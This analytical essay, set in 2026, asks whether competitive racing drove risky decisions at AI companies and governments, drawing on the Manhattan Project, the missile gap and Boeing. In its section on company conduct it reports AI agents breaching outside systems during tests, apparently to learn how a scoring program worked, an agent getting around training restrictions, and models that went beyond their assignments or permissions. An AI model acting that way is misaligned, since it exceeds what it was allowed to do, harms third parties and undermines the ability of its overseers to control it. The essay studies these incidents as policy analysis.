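Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to give research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some then learned that the division they chose had done badly, and they gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had inherited the bad choice from someone else gave about $9 million. But the effect is not dependable. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little sign of it in a series of marketing experiments in 1993. Extra money can also be a sensible way to rescue a weak division.

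The 737 MAX fits the theory only in part, because the programme was not failing and airlines had ordered thousands of the planes. Boeing's managers were committed to a date and a sales promise, and each warning threatened both. The House committee found that the programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who certified planes on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. This is good evidence that people felt pressure from the deadline, but it can't show that any particular engineer would have decided differently without that pressure.

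Rivals' launch dates affect AI companies too. In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says there have been several cases of teams having to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor, though she does not name them. An AI developer can correct some mistakes faster than Boeing could, because it can take a model on its own servers offline within hours. That makes an early release less dangerous but more tempting, and withdrawing the model doesn't help once the weights are public or the harm is done.

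### Racing a rival who has stopped

Belfield mainly argues that the United States has twice sprinted against an opponent who was not sprinting. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because they feared Hitler would get one first. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, an official panel warned of a "missile gap". The CIA and the Air Force came to expect several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest.

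| | German bomb | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Americans commit to a sprint | October 1941 | From late 1957 |
| Rival decides against one | June 1942 | 1958 |
| American insiders learn the truth | Late 1944 | 1961 |
| What the United States did next | Finished the bomb and dropped two on Japan | Kept building missiles |

Germany's leaders gave up on a full programme mainly because their physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because other weapons needed the materials and workers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had chosen not to build many. Ellsberg remembers the 1961 intelligence estimate as exactly four, when the United States had about 40. (A declassified estimate from that September says 10 to 25 launchers, which was still nowhere near several hundred.)

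Given what Americans could find out, starting the Manhattan Project was probably not a mistake. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and nobody in Washington could visit their laboratories. Suppose a physicist in 1941 thought an American bomb would do 10 units of harm to the world and a bomb that only Hitler had would do 100. If an American bomb would prevent a German monopoly, the project was worthwhile as long as the chance of that monopoly was above 10%. Belfield calls the decision to begin arguably right. One commenter on his essay thinks it was clearly right, because wrongly assuming Hitler would not get a bomb would have been so much worse than wrongly assuming he would.

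By the end of 1944, the chance of a German atomic bomb was close to zero. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, learned that autumn that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist who did, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. One commenter notes that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Staying was hard to justify for anyone who had joined only to stop Hitler. The government also wanted to defeat Japan, and that aim did not depend on what Germany did.

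With the missile gap, people inside the government had better grounds for doubt. Army and Navy intelligence officers disagreed with the high estimates, but officials sidelined them. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimates, also stood to receive many of the new missiles. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the gap in his 1960 campaign, and Belfield says it is still unclear whether he believed it existed. The estimate that disproved the gap was classified above Top Secret, so most of the people whose work depended on knowing the truth did not learn it.

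Correcting the error was also dangerous. In October 1961 a senior American official announced in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Soviet leaders saw the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

Belfield estimates that the two sprints brought forward the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the build-up of missiles by about five years. Those figures are guesses about what would have happened without the sprints. A larger objection is that he picked cases in which people overestimated a rival, when they have also underestimated one. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build its own bomb, and it needed four. Belfield accepts that his cases don't show which error is more common, and says he meant them as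 a prompt to check.

Announcing one's own restraint does not always convince rivals that it is real. In 1969 President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were lying, and in the 1970s they built the largest such programme in history.

### Does groupthink add anything?

Many popular accounts would explain most of these failures as groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1972 to explain how close-knit groups of capable people made terrible decisions, such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In his theory, members of such groups under stress care more about agreeing than about judging the options realistically, so they suppress their doubts and ignore alternatives.

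Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve say experiments have given Janis's theory "only weak support". In their own experiments, groups made poor decisions when the researchers increased both cohesion and the threat to members' self-esteem. But cohesion and threat had separate effects on the symptoms members reported, whereas the theory implies that the combination should be especially harmful. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulated conflict in which groups solved problems less well after a large rise in perceived threat, whether or not cohesion had also risen. Staw and colleagues had already pointed out that every case Janis used involved an outside threat, so threat may have caused the effects he attributed to cohesion.

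Groupthink also fits the historical cases poorly. Thirty-four people from two organisations took part in the discussion before the Challenger launch, and several engineers openly argued against launching. At Boeing, people raised the right questions about MCAS in writing. In both cases, managers overrode the doubts or failed to pass them on.

Turner and her co-authors found that groups under the same conditions made better decisions when they were given an excuse in advance for performing badly. This suggests that groups decide badly partly because they want to protect their good opinion of themselves. A team that has publicly called itself the most responsible developer may find it especially hard to admit that its model isn't ready. Beyond this, the idea of "groupthink" adds little to what threat, hurry and an early consensus already explain. It can also lead a company to work on its team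 spirit when it should be asking whether bad news reaches the person who decides.

### What AI companies can know about one another

AI executives can't repeat the mistake of 1942 exactly. OpenAI knows that Anthropic is building powerful models, because anyone can pay to use them. But executives can still misjudge how close the race is. Saunders, who spent three years as a safety researcher at OpenAI, warns developers in *Principles for the AGI Race* not to "race your own shadow" by assuming that a rival is close without checking. He sees a fairly close contest among Western companies in benchmark scores, but thinks it is harder to tell how good each company is. A rival that caught up by copying may be unable to overtake the leader.

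Unreleased models make it harder to judge who is ahead. Suppose two companies are level, each keeps a new model private for four months, and scores on a combined index rise by 15 points a year. An executive who compares her own newest model with her rival's newest public one will see a false five-point lead. If she then worries about what the rival might be hiding, she may think she is behind. Comparing only released models is fairer, provided both companies hold theirs back for about the same time. Outsiders can also underestimate hidden progress, as the Americans did with the Soviet bomb and METR's staff did before they saw Anthropic's internal data.

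No benchmark can show whether a rival would slow down if others did, and in both of Belfield's cases the Americans were wrong about what the rival had decided. But the heads of AI companies can ask one another, which Roosevelt could not do with Hitler. Several companies publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Public support is easy to give, so it doesn't prove that any of them would slow down, but it gives an executive a reason to check before assuming that rivals never will.

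American companies know less about China. According to Pillay, Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risks losing control of AI and building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. In 2022, Belfield worried about an American sprint to AGI driven by fear of a Chinese one that might not exist. Saunders doesn't rule out such a race, but thinks anyone who proposes one should first track how many data centres China is building. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a count would put a rough upper limit on what Chinese developers can train. It would be much weaker evidence of how good their methods are, or of what China's leaders intend to do with them.

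## What have AI companies done under pressure?

In 2026 Anthropic weakened a safety pledge, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests, and OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical for cyber risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. But companies also stopped training runs and held back finished models, which suggests they didn't care only about speed.

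For each decision, it helps to ask what the company knew, what else it could have done, what evidence shows that competition caused the decision, and what harm resulted. The role of competition is often the hardest to establish, because competing companies also make mistakes they would have made without competition.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, links what its models can do to the safeguards it should have. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

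The new rule depends on where competitors stand, which is unusually direct evidence that competition caused this change. The rule also makes some sense, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a developer with a larger lead can be more careful, and a company that stops alone may delay AGI only until the next company builds it.

Anthropic could instead have limited the pause to, say, three months, or promised to pause whenever its main rivals made the same promise. A pledge can also influence rivals. In a trust game, OpenAI might be careful only if it thinks Anthropic is more likely than not to be careful too. If the pledge had raised OpenAI's estimate of that likelihood from 40% to 60%, dropping it would give OpenAI a reason to rush, even though AI was no more or less dangerous than before. Nobody has shown that the pledge had such an effect.

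The new condition is also hard to apply. Anthropic has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. In September, for example, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful model just days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. And if Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals, it may gain the significant lead that would remove its excuse for not pausing.

Risk reports are a weaker safeguard than a pledge to pause, because a company can publish one and carry on, but they give outsiders something to criticise. In the first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim and had overlooked the possibility that progress was already accelerating. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review.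 The criticism improved the report, but METR made it about two months after testing a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The best-documented of the 2026 agent incidents began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

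Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of those tests took place in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The companies already knew that agents might act without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. Without predicting exactly what an agent would do in July, they could have confirmed before each test that the agent was cut off from the outside world, and monitored it closely enough to stop it quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

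Better checks might even have saved time. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. If a thorough check of the test had delayed that training by one day, the check would still have saved time on average, provided it lowered the chance of a 14-day pause by more than one in 14, or about 7 percentage points. The harm to Hugging Face and the damage to OpenAI's reputation make the case for checking stronger.

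There is much less evidence that competition caused these failures. Rushed engineers probably make more mistakes, and Helen Toner has described AI teams skipping steps to launch before a rival. But no public evidence links any of these failures to a particular deadline, and organisations without rivals also misconfigure computers.

In a longer lapse at Anthropic, a safeguard failed without any obvious race. The company uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. A routine automatic test of the filters could have revealed the problem months earlier while barely slowing the company down.

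### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates how much its models could help with cyberattacks, and Critical is the level above High. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first Critical rating for cyber risk, and two days later it began releasing the model.

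OpenAI therefore knew about the danger and took precautions. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. It could have kept the whole model within that group for longer while outsiders tested the safeguards. That would have delayed both sales and Astra's benefits for science and programming.

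The remaining risk is difficult to estimate. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The result shows that Astra depends more on its safeguards than the earlier model did, but the tests did not measure how often those safeguards fail.

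Three days after Astra's release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own. That makes it plausible that competition affected the timing of Astra's release. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI must already have been preparing its launch by then.

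A company that can't slow down alone can ask governments for rules that also bind its rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, but Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company could consistently support national rules and oppose state ones if it preferred a single law. Opposing the audits themselves would be harder to reconcile with the claim that only competition prevents OpenAI from being more careful.

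### Training pauses and a shelved model

Despite competitive pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

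On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run, then announced another pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

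A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

This pause is the best evidence that AI companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 less than a week before the report, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to answer with a new model. OpenAI also acted on internal tests, before the public had access to GPT-6.1, whereas most earlier pauses followed a failure.

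OpenAI may still have acted partly out of self-interest. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public failure could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that the company would hold back a profitable model whose main danger was a small chance of a worldwide disaster.

The pauses also delayed progress less than their names suggest. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave that length about 8% shorter for a company's models than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI stopped only part of its work. A longer pause would set a company back further, but a company that says it can't pause for even two weeks is probably exaggerating.

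By November, work on new models had resumed or continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August. Its September pause had no fixed end, but Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. OpenAI therefore had a successor ready for outsiders to use by around then. The testing doesn't show when OpenAI trained the model or which safeguards it added first. Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models between August and October, so its pause can't have stopped development for long.

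### Anthropic's autumn

Anthropic's decisions in the autumn of 2026 are the hardest to judge. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR estimated that his company was then progressing about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed its first confidential papers in June, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

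| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a share sale |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a risk report covering its models up to 15 July |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| September–October | Anthropic finishes training Model 4, which it has not released |
| 26 October | Anthropic makes its share sale documents public |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
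| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic's progress and its review of the risk report |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

#### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

The threshold comes from the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July. Cotra describes its two conditions:

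1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The automation of that research could plausibly explain the speed-up, rather than more computing power or some other input.

Anthropic is not committed to stopping when it reaches the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have safeguards in place by then, including security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers and close monitoring of its own AI development. If Anthropic is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, those safeguards may also be late.

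In August, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". The statement was accurate on the confidential measure that gave METR a figure of 1.97, but it would also have been accurate at 1.1, so readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

The threshold also depends on what Anthropic expects. If the company measured a factor of 1.97 and expected its next model to raise it to 2.1, it would already have met the first condition, even though every measurement so far was below 2. A statement about past progress is therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

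Later statements added little. In September, thezvi notes, Anthropic put the factor at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5, and it gave 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. "Less than 2", "at least 1.5" and "1.7" could all describe an unchanged pace.

METR's fullest criticism is in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning should come while the danger is still low.

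METR published that view 113 days after 15 July, and in the meantime Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4. When each model takes a month or two to train, a review that takes almost four months is too late to help decide whether to train the next one, though it can still correct the record. Some of the delay was because METR was thorough. A quicker review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only the company's internal report to examine the danger that models might act against people's wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. It had itself raised its estimate of that danger from very low to low.

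Anthropic moved closer to METR's position during November. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that the company had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours then reported that Anthropic had said the same in a later filing, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. At the time of that report, Anthropic had said nothing about the implications except that it was evaluating them.

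Some doubt remains about whether progress doubled. Toby Ord thinks the unusually large training run behind Mythos caused a one-time jump, and that without that jump the factor is 1.4, well short of Anthropic's threshold. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence, which outsiders can't check.

#### What the share sale changed

Going public gave Anthropic a reason to reassure investors that it would keep growing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the October documents in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He interprets them to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In his September essay, Amodei had written that using AI to improve AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", according to Scripps News.

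Companies list every danger to their business they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about rivals doesn't prove what executives think. But Mowshowitz also found that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would take the steps Amodei had proposed for pacing development only if the whole industry took them. This is strong evidence that competition affected the decision to keep going.

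Financial need is a less convincing explanation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the payments due over the next year would slightly exceed its revenue, before salaries and other costs.

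But Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate with no revenue. Anthropic then expected about $79 billion from the share sale and $26 billion more from business partners such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It could probably have afforded to delay a model for several months.

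Existing shareholders would have lost more from a delay than Anthropic would have. If a delay had lowered the sale price by 10%, Anthropic would have raised about $8 billion less, a small loss for a company with more than $200 billion. The shares that its founders, employees and earlier investors already held would have been worth roughly $100 billion less. The people deciding whether to delay therefore had a much stronger financial reason to hurry than the company did. No public evidence shows that this influenced them.

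Anthropic's third-quarter accounts can also be read in more than one way. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says that Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss because it bought $5 billion of computing on short notice. Amodei called for slower progress in the same quarter. But Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so it may have needed the computing for its customers.

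Anthropic's public shareholders can't force it to go faster by voting. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The co-founders therefore bear more responsibility for the company's pace than the managers of most listed companies would. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees, some of whom could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading.

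Anthropic's IPO went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion for the company and its existing shareholders, more than any previous listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would pace both training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

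This promise goes further than what Mowshowitz found in the October documents, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But Amodei didn't name a test that a model must pass or a safeguard that must come first, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had broken it. The analysis that Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November is meant to cover new security measures and how far the company has met its own policy. It would be most useful if it listed the safeguards due at the threshold and the date when each was or will be ready.

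#### Evidence in Anthropic's favour

Anthropic also did things that are hard to explain as simply trying to win. It invited METR to examine its data, and two weeks before the share sale METR published its finding that the company might have missed its own early warning. A company concerned only with its share price could have refused the assessment or delayed it until after the sale. McCandlish also openly called the redactions "a tradeoff", according to ETV Bharat.

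Anthropic also limits who can use some of its models. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and in August the company had no plans to release Model 2. These limits reduce the danger that outsiders will misuse the models, but they do much less to reduce the danger of AI speeding up AI research, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Some of the Anthropic staff who best understand the dangers of moving quickly remain worried. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, wrote that it was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

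### Which decisions were mistakes?

| Decision or failure | Evidence that competition caused it | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Strong | Deliberate trade-off |
| Agents reach outside systems | Weak | Avoidable mistake |
| Anthropic's biological weapons filters don't run for contractors | None public | Avoidable mistake |
| OpenAI releases Astra | Moderate | Deliberate trade-off, but outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were good enough |
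| Anthropic reports a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2" | Weak | Outsiders can't judge |
| Anthropic keeps training while calling for a slowdown | Strong | Deliberate trade-off, and possibly a mistake |

The clearest mistakes show the least evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not want their agents to attack strangers, and better checks would have taken few resources. This judgment is less certain for Meta and Google, because less is known about the incidents there. Competition more obviously influenced decisions that executives made knowingly, such as dropping the pledge to pause. Critics can reasonably call those decisions reckless, but the executives were not overlooking an obvious fact.

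Anthropic's August statement could have been an honest summary of uncertain data, an attempt to avoid admitting how close the threshold was, or a failure to apply the part of the threshold about expected progress. To tell these apart, someone would need to know what Anthropic's leaders expected from their next models when they published the report.

Whether Anthropic was right to keep training depends on what its rivals would have done if it had paused. Amodei's position is consistent if he believed they would use a pause to overtake Anthropic. But several rivals, including OpenAI, had publicly supported his call. If they would have slowed down together and Anthropic didn't try to find out, it made an avoidable mistake. If its leaders asked and got no reliable commitment, carrying on may have been the best choice they could make alone.

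## How have governments responded?

A government can make every AI developer in its territory slow down at once, which no company can do alone. Several companies said in the autumn of 2026 that they wanted something like this. The US government has so far offered them a voluntary agreement and opened talks with China. The European Union and some American states have binding laws, but none of them restricts how fast a company may improve its models.

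### Pressures on governments

American officials and AI companies worry that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, Axios reports. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

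Governments also fear what a slowdown would do to the economy. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. If a compulsory pause cut that portion by a quarter, the whole market would fall by 10%, even if no other share prices changed. President Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

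In a September poll that the Associated Press helped run, by contrast, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll at the November midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But that question combined two issues, and many people who dislike data centres are worried about electricity bills and noise. The exit poll is therefore weak evidence that voters want a pause in AI research.

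Finally, governments rely on AI companies for information. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. This deadline would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, because the 48 hours start only when the company detects the incident.

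### Rules and their start dates

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and outside auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, though the Associated Press notes that it left room for regulation later.

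Outside audits could reassure careful companies that their rivals are careful too, but only if companies learn each other's results. The accord also has no legal penalty to deter a company that would gain by cheating.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A company might accept such a fine to beat a rival, so the power to order a model's withdrawal is probably the stronger deterrent.

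| Law | Start date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier AI | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
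| EU, high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Check AI that companies use for sensitive purposes, such as hiring |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, as The National Law Review reported.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to limit the states' role in AI policy and put the federal government in charge. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force, according to *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025). The National Law Review still expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to set the standard companies have to meet, because the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to override those laws.

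The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research in 2027, or by mid-2028 on a more cautious reading of its evidence. The rules on general-purpose models in Europe, California and New York will all apply by then. The EU's high-risk rules may not take effect in time, but they mostly concern how businesses use AI, which affects the pace of AI research less.

The laws' scope is a bigger problem than their dates. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model that an American company uses only to speed up its own research.

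### What the new Congress intends

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their proposals include federal safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. The proposal most relevant to short timelines is a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is preparing. It would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

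Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans support AI safety bills, but Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. It therefore looks unlikely that a broad federal law will pass before Trump leaves office in January 2029, though Congress may pass narrower measures or attach them to a defence bill.

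Even a bill that passes could take effect too late. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a year and a half before its start date. If Congress passed a law in July 2027 with the same delay, it would take effect in early 2029. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing its AI law to enforcing it.

Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power to act. On 7 November *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, some tied to blacklisted firms, to buy or assemble servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned five days later over a suspected spying scandal, but Nvidia later reinstated him. On 16 November the department issued a rule, without needing a vote in Congress, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data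 centres.

### Talks with China

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. In September they added a channel for defusing serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would reveal.

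Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. An attack by an escaped AI agent might look like a deliberate attack by the country it came from, so a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Without compulsory reporting in the US, the White House might be unable to give that explanation until a company chose to report the incident.

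*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a session of the dialogue. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024, but little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

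Trump went further the next day, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, "may be too super". This was a change for Trump, who had previously said that regulation would help China. But he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

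The talks could make a crisis less dangerous, but nothing the two governments have announced would slow AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most their relationship allows. He says China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Racing on a belief about China

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American sprint to superintelligence would create three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI that the winner builds.

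They argue that AI could lead to war partly because it is hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles, but two governments could look at the same AI systems and each conclude that it was ahead. Both might then expect to win a war. A government might also attack first if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis to start because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

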